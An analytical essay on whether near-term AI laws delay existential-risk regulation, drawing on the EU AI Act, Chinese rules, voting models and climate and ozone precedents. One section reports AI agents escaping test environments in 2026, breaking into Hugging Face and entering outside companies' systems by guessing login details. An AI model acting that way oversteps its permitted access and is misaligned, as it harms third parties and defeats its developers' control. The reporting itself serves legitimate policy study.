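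Ball supports some AI regulation. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after the abilities of new "reasoning" models impressed him. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so a legislature that later changed its mind about the danger would have little to undo. Ball favours measures that would be worthwhile in many possible futures, and he points out that precautions against catastrophe often make ordinary products safer too. He also prefers rules for whole companies to rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because he expects those thresholds to become outdated.

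### A product law with a chapter added

The EU's AI Act is the best test of lock-in so far, because it began as a law about nearer harms and lawmakers had to adapt it to much more general systems before they finished it.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on the rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Most of its requirements applied to "high-risk" uses, including sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A company would have to make sure its system met standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before selling it with the CE mark that those other products carry.

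This design depends on knowing a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider has in mind. A program that sorts job applications has an obvious purpose, but a model that can write code, translate poetry and explain virology has no particular one.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The member states had already drafted some provisions on general-purpose AI, and the European Parliament proposed stronger ones in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and suggested that companies regulate themselves. A few weeks later, the negotiators still agreed on a separate chapter for these models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

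The chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. It names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

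These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to get access to models, evaluate them, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

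Legislators therefore did almost exactly what Samin says is hard. Before passing a bill about job applications and exam marking, they added duties that extend to loss of control. Already having a bill probably helped, since the Commission, Parliament and member states were already negotiating. But there was little lock-in at that point, because no company yet had to comply with the Act. The Act may be harder to change after companies have built their compliance departments around it.

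The EU also probably could not have passed the law Samin wanted, because it can legislate only where its treaties allow. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the single market, and it excludes military and national security uses. A law written from the start to prevent extinction would probably have relied on the same power and closely resembled a product law. If so, the EU's treaties explain the AI Act's design better than its early interest in hiring software does.

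According to *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), laws in South Korea and Vietnam and proposals in Canada and Brazil also treat AI as a product. This could make the approach harder to change internationally. Countries that agreed on a treaty about training dangerous systems would share a vocabulary, but each would have to fit the treaty into a law about selling products.

### Tools made for predictive AI

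Many of the regulators' tools are also older than the models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that policymakers spent a decade developing audits and impact assessments for systems that predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An auditor can test such a system on past borrowers it has not seen and compare its predictions with what happened. The auditor can also check whether it makes more mistakes about one group of people than another.

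General-purpose models have no such answer sheet. Developers test them for broad abilities such as reasoning, but the results often poorly predict how well a model will do a particular job. The results can also change with a little more training or differently worded instructions. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, for relying on developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm.

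The harms from general-purpose models also have less in common. Systems that screen people for jobs, loans or flats all raise questions about fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model also raises questions about copyright, libel and nerve agents, which fall under different laws and need different experts. Responsibility is harder to assign, because one company may train the model, another may adapt it and a third may build it into a product. New Mexico's HB 60 overlooks these differences. Its definition of AI includes systems that generate content, but it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but very little sense for a chatbot.

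When lawmakers regulate the model itself, they tend to rely on what they can measure, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues warn that companies can design around such measures, as seed producers did with EU law on genetically altered crops. The law targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, so producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. The law did not cover the resulting crops, which may be just as risky or riskier. An AI company could similarly look for ways to produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

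They mainly recommend regulating what people do with AI and what results from it. Followed strictly, this would widen the coverage gap that worries Samin, because a model still in training has no public uses yet. But they allow technical thresholds as a last resort, when rules on uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. They add that technical rules can take effect before anyone builds a dangerous system, which matters most when the damage would be irreversible. A limit on training to prevent extinction is a good candidate for this exception, though people disagree about whether existential risk is plausible enough to qualify.

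### Agents that escaped during testing

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents got out of their test environments, which raised the question of whether a product law covers a model that nobody has put on sale. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by finding information online and guessing login details.

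OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ‘currently assessing’ OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission is assessing the companies' replies to its requests.

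The text of the Act gives the companies a strong argument. Its rules apply to providers that place a general-purpose model "on the market", which means supplying it commercially in the EU. One clause excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Another excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Some lawyers conclude that, because of these exemptions, the Commission has no authority over either incident.

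The Commission can answer that a developer's duties begin long before a sale. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's life from its large pre-training run, the first stage in which it learns from data. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from then until the model is retired. According to Bloomberg's sources, the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading is easier to apply to a model that the company sells or is about to sell than to one it never intends to release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal-only research model played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face attack.

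Andrš argues that models like this may still fall under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines four arguments for the same conclusion and the objections to them. The word "solely" may matter here, because if a company also uses a research model to write code for its products, research is no longer the model's only purpose.

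The Act's exclusion for testing does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI had tried to keep its models isolated, but the agents still reached the real world. A court would have to decide whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one, which legislators probably did not consider when they wrote the clause.

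Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest powers concern sales, and the Act does not ban training a more capable model. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall does nothing about a model that has never left the company. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut a model down and switched to a different one. A fine would hurt more, and Pandit suggests requiring safeguards such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

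Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act, unlike the laws of California and New York, required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but they warn that future incidents may not have to be reported. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it did not submit a required report about an earlier escape in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

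The Hugging Face case will make the law clearer, but it could either reduce lock-in or increase it. If the EU's courts accept the Commission's reading, a chapter in a product law will cover laboratory testing without any new legislation. If they reject it, the ruling will exempt testing, and only an amendment can change that.

The clearest sign of backfire in Europe is a Commission spokesperson's statement in September that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Journalists had asked about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which argued that AI development must slow down so that safety research can catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the idea. The reply is close to what Dickens calls regulation fatigue.

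This is only one remark, though, and in the same month Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss the pace of development. Even without an AI Act, the Commission might have had no better answer for Amodei, since it had spent the previous two years trying to reduce the burden of EU rules on business.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

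The EU had amended the AI Act by the time the Commission said this. The 2026 changes were nearly the opposite of what one would expect if near-term rules push existential-risk rules aside. In that case, legislators under pressure to cut regulation would have kept the rules on hiring and credit and given up the ones on loss of control.

| Part of the Act | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
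| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as lifts | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Teaching staff about AI | Employers must ensure that staff know enough | Employers must take steps to support learning |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
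| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Still in force |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | From August 2026 | No delay |

The new dates for high-risk systems come from a Council announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The postponed rules deal with discrimination, unsafe products and similar harms. The amendment kept the duties that bear on loss of control. It also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says they roll back nothing already in force. That is slightly too generous, because the amendment weakened the duty to teach staff about AI, which already applied.

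This is only weak evidence against the backfire claim. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The high-risk rules needed both and affect companies in almost every industry. The systemic-risk rules affect a small number of AI developers that already had a code of practice to follow. Legislators may have kept the systemic-risk duties because it was easy to do so, not because they cared more about loss of control than about fair hiring.

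The amendment also shows how fast the EU can change the Act. The original took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment took about eight months. The European Commission proposed it in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The same package included the ban on sexual images, which followed a scandal involving the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. A public scandal and a bill already under way were enough to add a new prohibition, which suggests that the Act's text is not very hard to change.

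Its design may be more so. For developers, the new ban covers only selling these systems or putting them into service, and according to the preamble, it should not stop companies from developing the technical capability. That is reasonable for fake nude images, which do little harm until somebody can make and share them. The same wording in a rule on uncontrollable AI would leave out development, the most dangerous stage. To avoid that gap, future drafters would have to notice the difference before copying the Act's usual formula.

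### Keeping a law changeable

Legislators can prepare for change by including a review clause, which requires someone to reconsider the law at set times. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and the amending law cites this clause in explaining the new ban. A review has no legal effect until legislators act on it. Its main value is that supporters of a change don't have to persuade anyone to reopen the subject.

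A delegated power goes further and lets an agency change specified parts of a law without new legislation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold and add other measures of a model's abilities to reflect the state of the art (WilmerHale, 2025), though Parliament or the member states can block such a change. This answers part of Ball's complaint about thresholds becoming outdated, if the Commission uses the power in time.

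EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law. The Commission could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ operations and bring in many more models. It could add a new high-risk use within the areas the Act already lists, such as education or policing, but it could not add a new area. Turning a duty to assess risks into a ban on dangerous training runs would need a new law.

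Samin said he would worry less about a near-term rule with a robust mechanism for turning it into such a ban, but the AI Act does not have one. A law that met his condition might bar anyone from training a more capable model without an agency's permission once independent tests show that a model can evade its developer's control. Legislators would have to accept the possibility of a ban when they passed the law, so advocates of near-term rules would have to do much of the persuading they hope to put off. It would still be easier to get legislators to agree to a ban that may never take effect than to one that starts next month.

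Delegated powers can also weaken a law. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where companies can skip some of the high-risk requirements because other product laws already give equal protection. The Commission could also raise the 10²⁵ threshold instead of lowering it. *Testbed Europe* describes the Act as a space for constant experiment, which makes it less stable for the companies that must follow it. Someone who wants a lasting limit on dangerous AI should want some lock-in, because a rule that regulators can easily strengthen after an accident may also be easy to relax after a few years without one.

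### China's rules on content

China's first AI rules were largely about what people see online. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet, led work on rules for recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), AI-generated media (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and labels on AI-generated content (September 2025). Companies must register certain algorithms with the agency, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before launch. The rules on generative AI also forbid content that threatens state power or national unity.

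Those rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An earlier draft had also covered research and development. The resulting gap looks much like Europe's, although the motives were different. European legislators were thinking about products for sale, while Chinese regulators were thinking about censorship, which gives them little reason to cover text the public will never see.

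Samin's theory would predict that an agency built to control content would keep treating AI as a content problem. For a few years it mostly did, but it quickly added new rules on top of its existing ones. The agency issued its rules on AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and published draft rules on generative AI the following April. It called the final version "interim measures", so companies could expect further changes. Chinese ministries can issue rules like these without a vote in the legislature, which removes one of the obstacles that Samin describes. A comprehensive AI law does need such a vote. The government included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but it did not pass in either year.

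Chinese official documents have meanwhile begun to discuss loss of control over AI. A national standards committee included it in a voluntary AI safety framework in 2024 and gave it more attention in a second version a year later. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It says that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could endanger human survival, among other things. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026), Matt Sheehan, who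 studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

An essay and a promise of standards are not an x-risk rule, and officials can warn about a technology while their country races to build it. Still, Chinese officials began with labels and censorship and were discussing human survival less than five years after their first algorithm rules took effect, so the content rules evidently did not stop them from recognising a different danger. The promise of standards came from the planning agency, not the internet regulator, which may matter. If the planning agency or another ministry ends up supervising training, China will have got around the first regulator's narrow focus by giving the new job to another agency.

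## How a modest law changes what legislators will accept next

In most democracies, a stricter AI law needs a majority, and legislators compare it with whatever will stay in force if they reject it. If a modest law is already in force, rejecting the stricter one is more acceptable to them. Chinese ministries, by contrast, can add a rule without winning a vote.

### Choosing between a bill and the existing law

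Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes of this kind. In one of their examples, a school board that wants to spend as much as possible puts a budget to local voters, who can accept or reject it but can't amend it. If they reject it, the schools get a fallback amount that the law sets in advance, which may be last year's spending or nothing. If the fallback is nothing, voters who would like moderate spending will accept a lavish budget rather than leave the schools without money. If the fallback is a decent budget, they can reject the lavish one and the schools will still be funded.

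Oregon offered a way to test this. A school district there could spend up to a limit without asking voters. The limit was based on the district's 1916 budget and grew by 6% a year. Many districts had such a low base that this fallback was still zero in the 1970s. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, these districts would spend more than those with a generous base. They were still working on the statistical test when they published.

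The same reasoning applies to AI laws. In a simple example, laws range from 0 (no rules) to 100 (strict rules against existential risk, such as a ban on training dangerous systems). The legislator with the deciding vote prefers 50, and dislikes a law more the further it is from 50. Advocates of strict rules write a bill, which the legislature can only accept or reject.

With no law in place, rejecting the bill leaves the law at 0, which is 50 points from what the legislator wants. A bill at 100 is also 50 points away, so it just passes if the legislator votes yes when indifferent. If the legislature has already passed a modest law at 30, rejecting the new bill leaves the law only 20 points from the legislator's preference, so no bill above 70 can pass.

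If the legislator prefers a law of strictness *m* and the existing law has a lower strictness *q*, the strictest bill that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. Each point that a modest law adds to *q* lowers that limit by one point. Once *q* reaches *m*, no stricter bill can pass.

This argument for the backfire claim is simpler than Samin's. His relies on advocates having to explain a new danger late in the process, and on companies and voters having adapted to the first law. This one works even if everyone understands extinction risk perfectly and nobody has adapted to anything. The modest law does harm only because it is an improvement, since legislators who are fairly content with it will not accept an extreme bill to replace it.

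### Who writes the bill

The example assumes that the legislator minds a law that is too strict as much as one that is too weak. Suppose instead that each point above 50 bothers the legislator twice as much as each point below it. The strictest bill that can pass is then 75 with no law in place and 60 with a modest law at 30. The modest law still lowers the limit, but by 15 points instead of 30, and a bill at 100 would fail even without it.

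The result also depends on only the advocates being able to make proposals. If any legislator can offer an amendment, somebody will propose 50, which in this example beats every other proposal. The outcome is then 50 whether the existing law is at 0 or 30.

People who fear extinction rarely decide what a legislature votes on. If a committee chair who opposes all AI rules controls the agenda, no bill reaches a vote, so the law's strictness stays at 30 if the modest law passed earlier and at 0 if it didn't. The chair can't get the modest law repealed, because the deciding legislator prefers 30 to anything lower. In that case, the modest law only helps people who want stricter rules.

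Suppose advocates have a probability *p* of getting to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the law otherwise stays where it is. The average strictness of the resulting law is 100*p* without the modest law and 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 40*p*, with it. These are equal when *p* is one half, so the modest law lowers the average only if advocates have a better than even chance of getting to make the offer.

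Averages are a poor guide, though, if only a law close to 100 can prevent extinction. Someone who believes that, as Samin more or less does, will care about the chance of reaching 100. In this example, that chance is *p* without the modest law and zero with it, so passing the modest law lowers it however small *p* is.

### An incident, or a law about something else

Romer and Rosenthal studied a single vote by people whose preferences are known and fixed, and left out deals between legislators. But preferences about AI could change quickly. If an AI system causes a serious incident and the deciding legislator's preference rises from 50 to 70, the strictest bill that can pass is 2 × 70 − 30 = 110. That is above the top of the scale, so a bill at 100 passes again.

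The modest law still matters if the incident is less alarming. With no law in place, a legislator whose preference is 50 will accept a bill at 100. With a law at 30, that preference has to reach 65. If the incident moved the legislator only to 60, they would accept nothing above 90.

The argument also depends on legislators treating the modest law and a bill on existential risk as part of the same issue. A child-safety law may greatly improve the protection of children, but it leaves the law on existential risk at 0. If legislators treat the two as separate issues, an existential-risk bill at 100 can still pass. If they think of both as "AI regulation" and feel that the child-safety law has moved AI law in general from 0 to 10, for example, they will accept nothing above 90.

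In this model, weak rules on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, are the most likely to delay stronger ones, because they improve the law on the same question. Rules on jobs or children are the least likely to. The model therefore gives little support to Samin's main worry, which is about laws that legislators pass for the wrong reason. To apply it to those laws, he would have to show that legislators don't distinguish between reasons for regulating AI.

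### How early climate measures led to stricter ones

Under the formula, raising the legislator's preference by one point raises the limit by two, so a law at 30 makes up for lowering the limit if it raises that preference by 15. Dickens hopes for a shift like this, suggesting that weak AI rules may make politicians more open to strong ones. Climate policy researchers have a theory of how such a shift could happen, called policy sequencing.

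Economists have long recommended pricing carbon emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, as the cheapest way to cut them. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) points out that most governments supported clean technology before they priced carbon. It argues that California and the European Union used these early measures to build industries with an interest in cutting emissions and to make the necessary technology cheaper. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. Clean energy companies grow, support stricter policy and then grow further because of it.

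*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four obstacles that an early policy might remove: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose money, agencies without enough expertise, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. The paper looks for examples in Germany and California.

Germany began guaranteeing fixed prices for renewable electricity on a large scale in 2000, when solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. The guarantee created a protected market in which manufacturers could learn to make panels more cheaply, although global demand later caused much of the fall in costs. Germany and California both started with a target of 20% renewable electricity. Germany raised its target to 30% by 2020 and later to at least 80% by 2050, while California raised its target to 33% by 2020 and later to 50% by 2030.

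California's early measures also created political allies. In 2010, opponents of the state's climate law put an initiative on the ballot that would have effectively repealed it. Renewable energy companies, investors and electricity utilities that were used to the rules helped defend the law. The state could also give the new work to its Air Resources Board, which had expert staff and had regulated air pollution for decades.

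These measures also created obstacles. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies opposed replacing their subsidies with a stricter carbon price because the change would have endangered their business. Customers paid for the subsidies through a charge on their electricity bills, which rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013, and public criticism forced the government to reform the scheme.

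The case studies are weak evidence that early measures caused the later ones. Pahle and colleagues explain that proving this would require showing that an obstacle existed, that the early policy removed it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result, which they admit is very hard. They also chose Germany and California because they were among the world leaders on climate policy, which makes successful sequences easier to find. We would learn more about whether weak laws backfire by studying a country that passed one and then stopped.

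*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) sorts the climate policies of the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters into eight types, including subsidies, regulations and public information. Countries that adopted a national carbon price did so after adopting all or almost all of the other types. They also had more policies in place than countries without one, and those with the most policies tended to set higher prices.

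The pattern is consistent with early measures clearing the way for later ones, but it has other possible explanations. Linsenmeier and colleagues note that a government already planning a carbon price may pass subsidies first to ease its effects, in which case the later policy explains the earlier one. Growing public concern could also produce both. The study leaves out several pioneers of carbon pricing, including Sweden, Norway and Finland, because of gaps in the data. And the United States had many kinds of climate policy by 2020 but no national carbon price, so early steps don't guarantee that one will follow.

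Even when the sequence worked, countries took between 5 and 18 years on average to get from other policies to a carbon price. That may be too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

It is also unclear which companies would fill the solar industry's role. A law requiring safety tests creates work for testing companies, which might then support stricter tests, but they would have less reason to support a ban on new models because they need models to test. Age-verification companies would gain from child-safety laws but have no particular interest in rules on training. The best candidates may be companies that sell security for AI systems or equipment for monitoring chips, because a strict limit on training would need both. Companies that sell specialised AI, such as software for reading medical scans, might also gain if governments restricted more general systems.

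### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

Efforts to protect the ozone layer produced both a modest law that legislators failed to extend for years and a modest treaty that governments soon made much stricter. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics.

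In March 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in "non-essential" sprays, such as deodorants. Rowlands, in *International Regime Formation*, explains that officials chose sprays because companies already had other propellants, while refrigeration had no good substitute. The market had already begun to shift before the ban, with emissions from sprays falling from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

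The EPA then considered extending the rules to refrigerants, foams and solvents. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, more than double its 1976 estimate. But the United States added no major restrictions in the first half of the 1980s.

Rowlands finds that the ban was partly responsible. CFC use was falling worldwide, largely because of the ban, and this strengthened the impression that the problem was going away. Policymakers in effect counted the decline twice, because scientists had already allowed for it when they lowered their forecasts of ozone loss. This is the best historical evidence here for the backfire claim. The ban removed the part of the problem that was cheapest to fix, and what remained looked less urgent and was much more expensive to fix.

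Several other things happened at the same time, however. Scientists lowered their forecasts for reasons that had nothing to do with the ban. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and wanted less regulation. His first head of the EPA, Anne Gorsuch, dismissed ozone loss as another environmental scare. Reagan also required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, but nobody had good figures for the benefits of protecting the ozone layer. There was a recession, and studies for the EPA found possible substitutes for only a third of CFC uses.

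The European Community did not ban CFCs in sprays in the 1970s, yet Europeans did not keep up more pressure for strict rules than Americans did. In 1980 they agreed not to increase production capacity and to cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% from its 1976 level, but sales for that purpose had already dropped by more than 28%. Britain and France had lucrative exports to protect, and they suspected the United States of reviving the ozone issue to damage their supersonic airliner, Concorde. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the American ban may not have been the main reason for the pause, since strong industries and weak evidence could stall regulation without an earlier ban.

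The pause also affected research. In the late 1970s chemical companies expected more rules and looked for substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, spent about $70 million. By the early 1980s the companies no longer expected new restrictions, so they stopped. A DuPont director later said the programme ended "because there wasn't enough interest". The prospect of further regulation had kept the research going, and the existing ban on sprays didn't give companies the same incentive.

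If companies took a modest AI law as a sign that legislators had finished regulating AI, they would have less reason to develop, for example, ways to prove to inspectors what a training run contains, or to control systems they are not yet required to control. A law with a timetable for stricter requirements would be less likely to discourage this work.

British scientists reported in 1985 that a large hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The chemical industry was sceptical at first, but in 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs, and it revived its research. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Its main requirement was to cut the production and import of certain CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting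 Chemicals* (1993).

The aerosol ban may have helped bring about the treaty. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry on the ban credits it with making other countries more willing to discuss the problem. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans, but the larger European producers did not, and Rowlands describes talks in Rome in May 1986 as still deadlocked. The United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in sprays, which would have cost American companies nothing and opened export markets for their substitutes. So the ban gave the United States a reason to want an international rule, but the rule it proposed only extended its existing ban to other countries.

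A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act may have done more. It required the EPA to regulate substances that it judged likely to harm people by damaging the ozone layer. Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that this requirement later compelled the government to act, even though ozone ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems in an American poll around the start of 1988. Samin wanted near-term AI rules to work in a similar way. Legislators decided in advance what finding should lead to regulation, so their successors did not have to win the whole argument again. The amendment did not prevent the pause, because officials still had to make that finding.

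Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. But governments revised it repeatedly between 1988 and 1995, and moved from limiting CFCs to eliminating them. Once the treaty was in place, chemical companies raced to sell substitutes. DuPont spent over $30 million on them in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a, an important refrigerant, before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990. As substitutes became available, negotiators could demand faster cuts.

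This is close to what the theory of policy sequencing predicts, including that companies that help make one restriction possible can become an obstacle to the next. Some companies invested heavily in HCFCs, which harm the ozone layer less than CFCs but still harm it. An industry coalition then warned governments not to phase out these substitutes too quickly.

The treaty probably led to stricter rules more quickly than the aerosol ban did, both because of what it covered and because the science had become more certain. The ban applied only to products that companies could easily change, so it gave nobody a reason to invent a new refrigerant. The treaty limited the total supply of CFCs, so every company that used them had to start looking for alternatives. An AI law that forbids only what companies can cheaply give up, such as sexual chatbots for teenagers, resembles the ban. A limit on the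 total computing power that companies may use for training would be closer to the treaty, even if the first limit were generous.

Nine and a half years passed between the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol. People could survive that delay because ozone loss is gradual and the layer can recover. If a rule on near-term AI harms delayed further legislation for as long, dangerous systems might arrive before the next law did.

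### Waiting while the industry grows

Opposing modest laws to hold out for a strict one, as the agenda-setter model might tempt advocates to do, could make the strict law harder to pass. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race, adding politics to Collingridge's dilemma. He argues that governments learn what harm a new technology does mostly by watching people use it, but as more people use it, the industry becomes richer and better at blocking the rules that legislators eventually want.

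Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live in places that matter in elections. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

Callander agrees with Dean Ball that governments know too little to write the best rules, but he thinks taking time to learn has drawbacks. In the earlier example, suppose the industry's growing influence lowers the deciding legislator's preference by 5 points a year. With no law in place, the strictest bill that can pass falls from 100 today to 70 after three years. Passing a modest law at 30 today would lower that limit by the same amount. If advocates accept the modest law and also wait three years, the limit falls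 to 40. After a fourth year, the legislator is satisfied with the modest law and nothing stricter can pass.

So the harm done by waiting is a reason to regulate early, but it isn't by itself a reason to favour near-term rules. A child-safety law that leaves AI companies free to grow does not slow the AI race. It helps only if it changes who has power over AI, or if a legislature that passes it is then readier to act again soon.

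Callander suggests two ways to change who has power. Legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it. In the United States, the companies would then need a new law from Congress to remove that authority, which would be difficult because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The companies might still win over the agency. Alternatively, legislators could stop the same companies from accumulating different sources of political power, for instance by separating the businesses with the most money from those that employ the most people.

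He also warns that the first successful companies can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then have to copy those methods or face rules written against them. If someone found a safer way to build AI, a standard based on today's models could keep the safer AI off the market.

Callander's essay is a theoretical argument, and the cryptocurrency example shows only that a young industry can spend heavily on politics. The CFC producers were large and well organised when they stopped opposing international limits, so an industry's size does not determine which limits it will accept. But DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell its customers something else. If governments forbid ever more capable AI, a company whose investors are paying for it has no obvious substitute to offer them.

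## Whether small measures lower public demand for larger ones

Legislators respond to voters, so a near-term rule could also delay x-risk rules by making the public less eager for them. Worry about jobs or children might displace worry about extinction, and this could happen during a campaign even if no law passed. Or people might still worry about AI but feel, once a law was in force, that the government had dealt with the problem. Dickens's "regulation fatigue" refers to this second effect.

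### Fear of extinction and fear of nearer harms

Loi and colleagues complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They studied 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

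The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the New York Times. One group read five items about existential threats, another five about immediate harms, and a third five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

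The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the article's seven estimates of that effect are increases, mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The exception comes from the second study, where participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses and did not recur in the larger third study.

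The backfire claim concerns the opposite effect, whether attention to near-term harms lowers concern about existential risk. The experiments could have measured this, since one group read only about immediate harms. The article plots that group's ratings but reports no test of whether the headlines changed its fear of existential risk. The second study also asked about support for AI governance, but the article does not report the answers. The data are public, so other researchers could run both analyses.

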